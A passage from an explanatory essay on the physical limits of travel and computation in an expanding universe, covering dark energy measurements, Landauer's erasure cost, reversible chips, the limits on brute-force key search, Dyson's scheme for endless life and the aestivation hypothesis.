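The 16.5-billion-light-year limit depends on dark energy staying constant forever. Cosmologists describe its behaviour with a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy, known as a cosmological constant, has *w* = −1. If *w* is higher, dark energy thins out as space expands, and if *w* is lower, it becomes denser.

The main evidence for a change in dark energy comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. Researchers use this distance as a ruler to measure how fast space has expanded at different times. They combine the results with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, light left over from the early universe, and of type Ia supernovae,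 exploding stars whose brightness shows how far away they are.

*Looking beyond lambda* (Leauthaud and Riess, 2025) reports that the combined data from DESI's first three years disagreed with a cosmological constant by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernovae the analysis included. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch of at least 2.8 standard deviations about once in 200 tries, and one of at least 4.2 about once in 37,000. Physicists usually want 5 standard deviations before they claim a discovery.

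The strongest of these results has since weakened. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Model-independent Constraints on Dark Energy Density from CMB-SPA, DESI DR2 BAO*, used updated supernova measurements and found a mismatch of 3.0 to 3.2 when they assumed, as most studies do, that *w* changes linearly as space expands. The mismatch fell to between 2.3 and 2.8 when they instead estimated the density of dark energy at five points in the past.

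Other recent work still favours changing dark energy. In September, Lea (2026) reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* on a new catalogue that also suggests dark energy is not constant. It is hard to know how much this adds, because supernova catalogues often include many of the same explosions. In a November overview, *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quoted Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

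Even if the mismatch is real, changing dark energy may not be the cause. Wang and Wang trace most of the pattern to a disagreement between DESI's galaxies and the microwave background. An undetected error in either set of measurements could produce much of the signal, and they expect the Euclid and Roman space telescopes to test this. Changing dark energy would also worsen another problem. Measurements of nearby objects already show space expanding faster than the standard model predicts, and Leauthaud and Riess note that the best-fitting models with changing dark energy predict a rate even lower than the standard model's.

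Uneven matter might also explain the change in dark energy that DESI appears to have found. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a lumpy universe and worked out what 20 observers at random places in it would conclude. They adjusted the distances to match a universe with constant dark energy, but one observer, probably in an unusually dense region, still found a change similar to DESI's. The study used few observers and a simplified imitation of the survey, so it shows only that such a mistake is possible.

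The choice of method matters too. In *Beyond j=1*, Worsley, Chakraborty and Dunsby (2026) used three simple curves to describe the expansion directly, without first assuming a formula for *w*, and found that it stayed very close to what a constant would produce. The curves may be too rigid to follow a rapid change, but the result supports their warning that the data determine the expansion much better than they determine *w*.

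None of these measurements can show what dark energy will do next. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) fitted the usual straight-line formula and found that *w* is about −0.77 today and rising. Researchers chose this formula because it describes the past with only two numbers, and nothing in physics requires it to hold in the future. If it did hold, *w* would pass −1/3, where dark energy stops driving acceleration, by the time cosmic distances were 1.6 times what they are now. Dark energy would then fade away and the limit on travel would disappear.

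Gialamas and colleagues also tried a physical model, in which dark energy is the energy of a field rolling down a slope. If the field's energy becomes negative enough, it cancels the energy of everything else, expansion stops and space starts to contract. Using this model and the data, they calculated a 93.8% probability of eventual collapse.

That figure is much less alarming than it sounds. It assumes that the model is correct, and it depends heavily on which shapes of the slope the researchers considered plausible beforehand, because the data barely restrict the shape. In the version that fits the data best, the universe never collapses. The researchers also used supernova data from before the recalibration. Schilling's phrase for a collapse, a "remote possibility", seems to describe the evidence better.

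Ord's formula shows how much the limit could move. The table uses his values for the present expansion rate and the amounts of matter and dark energy, and changes only *w*:

| Future value of *w* | Reachable radius (billion light years) | Volume compared with a constant |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 | 0.65 |
| −1 (a constant) | 16.5 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 19.4 | 1.6 |
| −0.8 | 23.7 | 3 |
| above −1/3 | no limit | no limit |

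In the first case, dark energy would keep getting denser until it tore apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, about 115 billion years from now. DESI's results make this less likely, since they suggest *w* is above −1 today. In a collapse, galaxies that are now receding would eventually approach us, but the time left before the end would limit how far anyone could travel.

Ord doubts that even unlimited travel would provide unlimited resources. Physicists widely suspect that most matter will eventually decay, so travellers who arrived late enough might find only scattered particles that took more energy to collect than the particles could supply. Travellers would also meet other expanding civilisations sooner or later, however rare, and each civilisation would probably end up with a finite share of an infinite universe.

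## How much computation energy, matter and time can yield

Physics limits how much computation a civilisation could get from the energy and matter in its share of the reachable universe. Usable energy limits how much information a machine can erase. The energy a machine contains limits how fast it can work and, together with its size, how much information it can store. The speed of light limits how quickly distant parts can combine their results. These limits hold whether the machine uses silicon, superconductors or brain cells.

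### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0. The bit had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, that takes an amount of heat

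*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. The 3.5 × 10^67 joules that Krauss and Starkman thought anyone could gather in one place would pay for about 10^88. (Erasing would cost less in a colder universe.)

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Lloyd writes that John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information have a minimum heat release. NOT has no minimum because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random, they carry two bits of information, while the output carries only 0.81 bits. An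 AND that discards its inputs therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 1.19 *kT* ln 2 of heat on average.

### Measuring the heat

Nobody tested the limit for half a century, because the heat is so small. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) first tested it in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, using a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across. The bead floated in water, and a laser that switched rapidly between two spots gave it two places to rest, one representing 0 and the other 1. With the laser at full power, the bead would have taken about 50 minutes to hop between them by chance.

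To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the two places, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the chosen side, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the force on the bead and a camera's record of its path, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. As they made the cycles longer, the average heat settled at about *kT* ln 2, or 0.69 *kT*.

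Faster erasure released more heat. In a fuller account, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, fitted the results with

*Q* = *kT* × (ln 2 + *B*/*τ*)

where *τ* is how long the push lasts and *B* is 8.15 seconds. A push of 10 seconds costs about 1.5 *kT*, more than twice the minimum, and one of 40 seconds costs 0.9 *kT*. When the team fitted the first term as well, it came out at 0.72, close to the predicted 0.693.

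The experiment had some weaknesses. The bead ended up on the wrong side in at least 5% of cycles, and incomplete erasure has a lower minimum cost. For example, one set of runs succeeded only 80% of the time and released 0.26 *kT* on average, where the minimum for that success rate is 0.19 *kT*. To estimate the cost of complete erasure, the team averaged over the successful runs alone. They also left out any heat from changing the barrier, which they put at a tenth of the limit on the basis of simulations. (The paper gives this heat as 0.7 *kT*, which would be the whole limit, so it probably means 0.07.)

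In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) avoided most of these problems. Every hundredth of a second, a camera photographed a particle 200 nanometres wide. A computer calculated the force that a trap of the desired shape would exert at the particle's position, and electrodes applied it. This let the team make the barrier high enough for every erasure to succeed. The work per erasure approached 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* for very slow cycles. A 15-second cycle required about 2.1 *kT*.

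They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to either side. The particle could end up on either side, so no information was lost, and the work for very slow cycles was only 0.05 *kT*. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the evidence because the two procedures differed only in whether they erased the bit.

The limit applies only to the average, so single runs sometimes used less energy than the limit when the random jostling of the water happened to move the particle the right way. The results also exclude the energy used by the equipment. In a 15-second cycle, the laser that lit Jun's particle used about 10^19 times as much energy as the erasure itself.

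A lighter, springier memory can erase bits much faster. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. They found the same formula for slow erasures, but with a *B* of 0.004 seconds, so the beam can erase a bit about 2,000 times faster than the bead for the same extra heat.

If the erasure takes less than about two thousandths of a second, the beam has no time to pass its heat to the air. Squeezing two possible states into one then doubles the beam's temperature, which raises the minimum work from 0.69 *kT* to *kT*. Moving the beam quickly takes additional work. For an erasure lasting one vibration, however, a machine-learning program found a sequence of forces that took a quarter of the work of the simple method.

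### How far today's chips are from the limit

Bérut and colleagues wrote in 2012 that silicon circuits used about 1,000 times the Landauer limit for each operation, and cited predictions that circuits would reach it within a couple of decades. That now looks unlikely for ordinary chips. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) cites an industry roadmap on which the energy of a typical logic signal stops falling around 2030, at about 2 × 10^−16 joules, or 70,000 times the limit. The two multiples are probably based on different measures, but the roadmap suggests that shrinking ordinary circuits won't close the gap.

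Superconducting circuits come much closer to the limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that takes an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. It works at −269 °C, or about 4 kelvin, where the limit is 72 times lower than in a warm room. But a refrigerator has to move the heat from the chip to the room, and even a perfect one would use 71 joules of work for every joule it removed. With that work included, each flip would take five times the room-temperature limit, so cooling would not bring the machine any closer to that limit. The energy used for refrigeration would also reduce the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips to about 14,000-fold with a perfect refrigerator, and to less with a real one.

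### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid Landauer's limit by never erasing anything. For example, the Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Because the first two bits are still there, running the gate again restores the original state. Designers can build any logical operation from such gates.

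A long calculation, however, leaves behind a huge record of its intermediate steps, and erasing that record would release the heat after all. Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this in 1973. The computer runs the program while keeping the record, copies out the answer, and then runs the program backwards until the record is gone, leaving only the original input and the answer.

This takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary program, plus enough memory for the record. Extra steps can save some of that memory. Suppose a program has a million steps and leaves one entry in the record for each:

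| Method | Steps | Most the memory must hold at once |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole record, then run backwards | 2 million | 1 million entries |
| Clear the record every 1,000 steps, saving a checkpoint each time | 4 million | 1,000 entries and 1,000 checkpoints |

The second method takes longer because the computer has to run each stretch backwards to clear its entries, and later repeat the stretch to clear its checkpoint. A checkpoint is a copy of the program's whole working memory, so the saving depends on how large that memory is.

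Some erasure is still necessary. A machine that runs for years has to erase old data to make room for new inputs and answers. It also makes errors, and correcting each one means erasing at least one unwanted bit. Lloyd accepts that computation need not release heat in principle, but expects any real computer to release some.

Reversible circuits could save energy long before chips approach Landauer's limit. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing them, explains that a circuit can recover the charge in a signal only if it undoes the computation that put the charge there. An ordinary chip does not do this, so it loses all of the signal's energy, which is tens of thousands of times *kT* ln 2. However, reversible circuits need extra wires and extra steps to undo their work, and they have to carry along unwanted outputs.

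Recovering the charge also takes time. If a circuit with resistance *R* and capacitance *C* changes its voltage by *V* gradually over a time *t*, it loses about

*CV*² × *RC*/*t*

whereas an abrupt change loses *CV*²/2 however fast the circuit is. Doubling *t* halves the loss. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the start-up Vaire Computing, points out to FirstPrinciples that slowing the clock by half cuts consumption to a quarter. (She says "energy", but the figure fits power, since each operation loses half as much and there are half as many per second.) Two such chips can do the work of one fast chip for half the power.

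By the same arithmetic, a hundred chips running at a hundredth of the speed could do the same job with a hundredth of the power, if the job can be split among them. If each step has to wait for the one before it, the job takes a hundred times as long. Reversible computing therefore saves energy by using more matter, space and time, and someone short of those might prefer to accept the extra heat.

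### What reversible chips have achieved

Vaire has made the most progress with silicon. In May 2025 the company claimed that its components could halve the electricity that many computations need, though Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified this. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had kept the logic on its first chip simple because the engineers had concentrated on the resonator, the circuit that passes energy back and forth.

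Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 a Vaire test chip called Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. According to Vaire's Michael Frank, it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with this kind of on-board power supply. An outside expert said Vaire was closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Another warned that the method is slow and that using more chips to compensate raises the cost. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described the technology as promising but in need of further demonstrations.

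A 30% saving is useful, but it leaves a chip almost as far from Landauer's limit as before. Superconducting reversible circuits have come much closer. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 adder that also needs refrigeration but lost only 24 *kT* per junction, about 35 times the limit at its operating temperature.

### Limits on speed and memory

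Even a perfectly reversible computer can work only so fast. In the 1990s Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. Since each operation needs such a change, a computer can perform at most

2*E*/π*ħ*

operations a second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule. This energy isn't used up. A joule that stays in the machine for an hour supports the same rate for the whole hour. Dividing the work among more parts doesn't raise the total either, because with *N* parts each gets 1/*N* of the energy and runs 1/*N* as fast.

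Memory has a limit too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. This is why the Milky Way can hold only a finite amount of information. Packing a computer into a smaller space therefore lowers the most it could remember, but it lets the parts exchange results sooner.

Signal delays matter more as computers get larger. A signal would take over six minutes to cross a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and about 100,000 years to cross a computer spread over the whole galaxy. Such machines could do an enormous number of separate calculations, but a calculation that needed results from every part would have to wait for the signals to arrive.

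### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd combined these limits by imagining an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He assumes that all of its mass is available as energy, by Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*²:

| | One kilogram in one litre |
|---|---|
| Energy | 9.0 × 10^16 joules |
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Bits, by Bekenstein's limit | 1.6 × 10^42 |
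| Bits, by Lloyd's estimate | 2.1 × 10^31 |
| Operations per bit per second | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Time for light to cross it | 3.3 × 10^−10 seconds |

Lloyd's figure for memory is much lower than Bekenstein's limit because he counts the states that a litre of radiation with this energy could have. Allowing for more kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly. Each bit could change more than eight billion times while a signal crossed the laptop, so nearly all the work would have to be parallel.

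Compressing the laptop would reduce the waiting. At a radius of 1.5 × 10^−27 metres it would become a black hole, the only kind of object that reaches Bekenstein's limit. It could still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, but it would hold only 3.8 × 10^16 bits. Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after some 10^32 operations. Nobody knows whether a black hole could run a program.

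The full-sized laptop is an upper bound rather than a design. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. He also assumes complete control over every particle. The laptop would have to remove its errors as heat, and he calculates that it could tolerate at most about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, energy would have to pass through it at 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

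A less extreme version would store one bit on each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter. A kilogram has about 10^25 nuclei, and Lloyd estimates that together they could perform at most about 10^40 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts of heat, about 170 times the sunlight that strikes Earth, so the computation would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Reading out the whole memory at a trillion bits a second would take over 300,000 years.

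### How many factors of ten remain

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) asks how much room is left for progress in AI if people don't hold it back. It measures progress by effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. The estimates are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude left |
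|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| Better chips | about 6 |
| More chips, using sunlight on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's light | about 14 |

Together these come to 23 with Earth's sunlight and 32 with all of the Sun's. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the four figures differ considerably in reliability.

The estimate for chips starts from Landauer's limit of 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. A typical operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

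3 × 10^20 erasures per joule / 10 erasures per operation = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

Current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so they could improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The least certain number in this estimate is the 10 bits erased per operation, since a circuit that adds *a* to *b* and keeps *a* erases none. But using 1 or 100 instead would change the answer by only one order of magnitude.

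It is much less clear that anyone could build such a chip. Forethought cites an estimate that chips of the present kind can improve only about 200-fold, so the remaining factor of 15,000 would have to come from technology that doesn't exist yet. The experiments also found that erasure approaches the limit only when it is very slow. Six orders of magnitude is therefore not a forecast, and it isn't a firm ceiling either, because reversible chips could in principle go below the limit.

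For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could use 100 times that share. It then assumes that solar power on Earth could raise energy supply 3,000-fold, which gives a combined factor of 300,000. That much solar power would heat the planet. With today's panels, energy use could grow only 64-fold before the added heat reached 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Staying within that limit would cut the combined factor from five orders of magnitude to just under four.

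The figure for the whole Sun is probably too low. Data centres used an average of 47 billion watts in 2024, and Forethought attributes 10 to 20% of data-centre use to AI. The Sun's output is about 5 × 10^16 times AI's share, or nearly 17 orders of magnitude more. The figure is lower partly because Forethought assumes AI would still get only 10 to 30% of the supply.

The software estimate is much less well supported. It assumes that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought, writing before OpenAI had released any model called GPT-6, assumed that training one would take 10^29. If each operation were as useful in the model as in the brain, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's might add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint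 of 12.

This calculation uses no law of physics. Nobody knows how to convert brain-cell activity precisely into computer operations, and the count leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Even if the assumptions are right, the range from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude covers a factor of a million. Twelve orders of magnitude would mean training the same model with 10^17 operations, which would take about 10,000 joules on today's chips, enough to run a 50-watt laptop for a little over three minutes. That may be possible, but the comparison with the brain directly supports only the first five orders of magnitude, and weakly.

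### What brute force would take

Some problems would remain very hard even after all of these improvements. Many encryption systems protect messages with a 256-bit key, and an attacker who has no better method must try the keys one by one. There are 2^256 of them, or about 1.2 × 10^77. Merely counting through them means changing at least one bit each time. If each change erased a bit at room temperature, the least energy needed would be

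2^256 × *kT* ln 2 ≈ 3.3 × 10^56 joules

The Sun will emit about 1.2 × 10^44 joules in ten billion years, so the counting alone would use the lifetime output of nearly 3 trillion Suns, and testing all the keys would take far more energy.

This doesn't quite prove that brute force is impossible, because counting can be reversible. Every number has only one number before it, so a counter doesn't have to erase anything. At Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, a reversible computer as massive as the Sun could count through the keys in 67 days. If it made one error in every billion billion operations, correcting the errors would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 28,000 years. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but these limits don't rule it out.

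Doubling a key's length from 256 to 512 bits raises the number of possible keys to about 10^154. A computer that contained all the energy Krauss and Starkman thought anyone could gather in one place, and worked at Margolus and Levitin's limit, would still take about 2 × 10^45 years to count through them. The person using the key would only have to store 256 more bits.

Each doubling of computing power lets an attacker search keys one bit longer, so all 32 of Forethought's orders of magnitude would add only 106 bits. Without the gains from software, which can't speed up trying keys one by one, the increase would be 66 bits. Similarly, better measurements of a chaotic system add only a few days to a forecast.

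Quantum computers can search faster with a method Lov Grover published in 1996, which finds one key among *N* in about (π/4)√*N* steps, or 2.7 × 10^38 steps for a 256-bit key. If each step erased a single bit at room temperature, the erasures would take about 8 × 10^17 joules, which is about what the world now uses in 11 hours. A real search would need far more energy, because testing a key takes many operations and quantum computers need constant error correction.

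Time would be the bigger obstacle, since Grover's steps have to follow one another. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about 8 × 10^21 years. Splitting the keys among a hundred machines would make it only ten times faster, because the search time is proportional to the square root of the number of keys each machine has to search. Finishing within a century would take about 7 × 10^39 machines. If each weighed a gram, together they would weigh as much as 3.6 million Suns. Doubling the length of the key would cancel the quantum advantage. Researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's if all it can do is test keys.

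To do better, an attacker needs some structure in the problem. If every wrong guess revealed whether the right key was higher or lower, 256 guesses would be enough to find it. Some widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Those factors produce a repeating pattern in certain calculations, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could find that pattern quickly. Nobody has proved that the other ciphers in common use lack structure an attacker could exploit, so a more capable intelligence might find some. If a cipher has none, even the most intelligent attacker would have to search through the keys.

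## Whether waiting or slowing down allows endless computation

Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so an attacker with a colder computer needs less energy to search for a key. The universe is still cooling, and if the energy needed for each step could keep falling forever, a finite supply might be enough for a calculation that never ended.

### Dyson's ever longer sleeps

Freeman Dyson worked out such a scheme in *Time without end* (1979). He assumed that space would expand and cool forever, that physicists already knew the relevant laws, and that protons would never decay. Suppose someone copied a living creature into another form, scaling down every energy in it by some factor, and put the copy in surroundings colder by the same factor. Dyson conjectured that the copy would be alive and would feel exactly as the original did, but that everything it did would take longer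 by that factor.

At half the temperature, a thought would take twice as long and use half the energy, so the creature's power use would fall to a quarter. In general,

power = *k* × *f* × *Q* × *T*²

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *f* sets the pace of thought (one moment of awareness per second at 300 kelvin) and *Q* measures how much entropy each moment produces. For a person, who gives off about 200 watts, *Q* is roughly 10^23.

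Slowing down is not enough, because the creature also has to get rid of its heat. The heat it produces falls with the square of the temperature, but the most its electrons can radiate falls with the cube. A creature with a person's *Q* and as many electrons as a human body would overheat if it stayed awake below about 4 × 10^−18 kelvin. Dyson therefore proposed that it hibernate, since it could keep radiating heat while it slept.

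For example, suppose the creature spends half its remaining energy in each active spell, sleeps until it has lost the heat, and wakes at half the previous temperature:

| Active spell | Temperature | Share of the original energy used | Years awake | Years asleep afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | *T*/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | *T*/4 | 1/8 | 4 | 28 |
| 4 | *T*/8 | 1/16 | 8 | 120 |

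Each spell feels like one year to the creature. The energy it uses adds up to

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1

so the original store pays for infinitely many spells. The waits become very long. By the end of the twentieth sleep the creature would have experienced 20 years, while 730 billion years had passed outside.

Other schedules would also work. If the temperature falls as 1/*t*^*p*, where *t* is time, and the fraction of time the creature spends awake falls in proportion, its total experience is infinite when *p* is at most 1/2, and the total energy it uses is finite when *p* is above 1/3. The table shows *p* = 1/2, and a smaller value would let the creature think more often. Dyson called his answer tentative and admitted that it might only reflect his optimism.

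### The coldest that space can get

Dyson's creature needs surroundings that keep getting colder. In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion of space is accelerating, which at first sounds helpful, because faster expansion cools the radiation left over from the Big Bang more quickly. But if a cosmological constant causes the acceleration, there is a permanent horizon around every observer, and quantum theory implies that this horizon fills space with a very faint radiation of its own. Its temperature is

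*T* = *ħH* / 2π*k*

where *H* is the expansion rate and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. At an expansion rate of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, this is about 2.8 × 10^−30 kelvin. The rate stops falling once dark energy dominates, so the temperature stops falling too.

The leftover radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin, and its temperature halves whenever cosmic distances double. Reaching the minimum would take about a hundred halvings, or 1.2 trillion years. Ćirković and Radujkov calculate a similar time, 1.14 trillion years, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*. They add that radiation from other sources, such as decaying matter and black holes, could keep space warmer for far longer. They conclude that the cooling ends either way and Dyson's scheme fails.

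If the creature in the table started at 2.7 kelvin, it would reach the minimum after about a hundred spells. It would then have enough energy for only one or two more years of experience, because the energy needed for each year would stop falling.

A refrigerator could keep the creature colder than the surrounding space, but running it would use up the creature's stored energy. The horizon's radiation can't replace that energy. According to Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the radiation would warm a cold object, but cooling the object again would take more usable energy than the warming could supply. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson accepted that his scenario doesn't work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

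### How many bits the gathered energy could pay for

At the minimum temperature, the Landauer limit is about 2.6 × 10^−53 joules. In their later paper on computation, Krauss and Starkman divided the energy they thought a civilisation could gather in one place by this cost:

3.5 × 10^67 joules / 2.6 × 10^−53 joules per bit ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits

That is about 10^32 times as many as the same energy would allow in a warm room. The result is as uncertain as the energy estimate it is based on. If most matter is hard to use and the machines could extract only 4 × 10^64 joules, the total would be about 10^117.

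Exponential growth can far exceed even 10^120. A counter that erased one bit at each step could count through every 399-bit key with this energy, but not every 400-bit key. Krauss and Starkman point out that computing power couldn't keep doubling every 18 months for more than 600 years, since 400 doublings would bring it from a single bit to the limit.

They also considered a network of computers that use matter where they find it and send home only their results. This avoids the energy that radiation loses on the way, but each computer has to finish before it loses contact with home. At a fraction *x* of the distance to the horizon, it has

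(1/*H*) × ln((1 − *x*)/*x*)

to work in. With Krauss and Starkman's value of *H*, that is 31 billion years a tenth of the way out, 15 billion years a quarter of the way out, and no time at all halfway. They assumed that every computer would work at the greatest speed its energy allowed, and found that the network would process about a sixth as many bits as one central computer. (Their formulas give closer to a ninth, apparently because they left out a factor of ln 2 in the comparison.)

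The comparison is only approximate, because the central computer's total is a number of erasures and the network's total is a number of operations. A reversible central computer could perform far more than 1.35 × 10^120 operations. That figure limits how much information a civilisation could erase, and it limits thought only if thinking requires erasure.

The network would be the better choice if dark energy became denser over time. The horizon would then shrink and its temperature would rise, so early computation would take less energy than later computation. Krauss and Starkman estimate that if dark energy had a *w* of −1.2, the network could process up to ten billion times as much as the central computer, though both totals would be much smaller than with a cosmological constant.

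### Endless life under other kinds of dark energy

The minimum temperature is fixed only if dark energy never changes. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney considered dark energy that becomes less dense over time. If *w* stays constant at any value above −1, the expansion rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and the horizon's temperature falls with it. Dyson's scheme then works again, because it only needs the temperature to fall slightly faster than 1/*t*^(1/3).

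If *w* differed only slightly from −1, staying at −0.9 for example, the expansion of space would keep accelerating, but the minimum temperature would halve over roughly the next 100 billion years and never stop falling.

Freese and Kinney also tried models in which a rolling field supplies the dark energy, with energy proportional to φ^*n*, where φ is the field's strength. The scheme works if *n* is below −2. When *n* is −4, for example, the horizon's temperature falls as 1/*t*^(1/2), which is fast enough. When *n* is −1, it falls only as 1/*t*^(1/5), and the creature runs out of energy.

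These results show that acceleration by itself doesn't rule out endless life. But Krauss and Starkman had argued that Dyson's scheme would fail in any expanding universe. A sleeping creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break. The creature could also lose the ability to shed heat, because the background radiation thins out so quickly that the creature would meet only a finite number of photons over all future time.

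Their most general objection is that any finite object has a lowest energy level and a gap between that level and the next. Once the thermal energy of its surroundings is much smaller than this gap, the object can't take in or give out energy, so it can store information but can't process it.

Dyson replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), suggesting that both sides were right. Krauss and Starkman's argument holds for digital life, which stores information in separate states inside a fixed volume. Dyson contrasted this with an imaginary cloud of dust grains that exchange electric and magnetic signals. The cloud would spread out as it cooled, and the number of states open to each grain would grow with the cloud's size to the power of 3/2. A cloud a hundred times wider would have a thousand times as many states per grain, so there would be no fixed energy gap for the temperature to fall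 below.

The cloud's memory could therefore keep growing, but slowly, since multiplying a grain's possible states by a thousand adds only about ten bits. Dyson took the cloud from science fiction as an illustration, and nobody has shown how it could think. It also has to keep cooling, which a cosmological constant would eventually prevent.

Another reply, from Freese and Kinney, is that a growing horizon allows ever longer waves with ever lower energies, so a creature could always fall into a lower state. They call this argument speculative, and they aren't sure that such a creature would still count as finite. They also concede that in an accelerating universe nobody can keep adding matter to build more memory. Life might go on forever, but each individual could have only a finite number of different memories.

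### Sleeping until the universe is cold

Even with a cosmological constant, Dyson's creature would have done much better to go to sleep at once. It used half its energy in its first year, at 2.7 kelvin. At the minimum temperature, the same energy would have given it about 10^30 years.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, use this difference to explain why we see no aliens. They suggest that old civilisations might have claimed all the matter they wanted and then shut down until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season. A civilisation that could pause its thoughts would experience the wait as an instant. At the end of the wait, the energy in Earth's mass would allow more computation than the whole observable universe would today.

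Reversible computing wouldn't remove the reason to wait, they argue, because even a reversible computer has to erase some bits.

They acknowledge that the practical gain would be smaller than 10^30, because a working computer heats itself. A civilisation 50 megaparsecs in radius (163 million light years, the size of a supercluster of galaxies) that used just one watt would settle at about 3 × 10^−11 kelvin, ten billion billion times the minimum. The total it could compute with a given store rises only with the fourth root of how slowly it spends the energy, so cutting power 10,000-fold gives ten times as much computation. The table shows what it could do with its supercluster's ordinary matter:

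| How it uses the energy | Working temperature (kelvin) | Power (watts) | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10^33 years | 8 × 10^−6 | 6 × 10^21 | 10^90 |
| Within 6 × 10^44 years | 10^−8 | 10^10 | 10^93 |
| As slowly as possible | about 10^−30 | about 10^−75 | 10^115 |

(The paper gives 10^80 for the first row, but its own temperature and power imply 10^90.)

Sandberg and colleagues consider the middle row more realistic. Below about 10^−8 kelvin, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, in which a particle slips through the barrier that should hold a bit in place, and further cooling doesn't stop this. Space will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. The gain over computing at today's 2.7 kelvin would be a factor of about 300 million. Even this requires protons to last 6 × 10^44 years, and nobody knows whether they will. If the work had to finish within 10^33 years,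 the gain would be a factor of a few hundred thousand. In the bottom row, the civilisation would have to pause for about 100 million billion years after each erasure to get rid of the heat.

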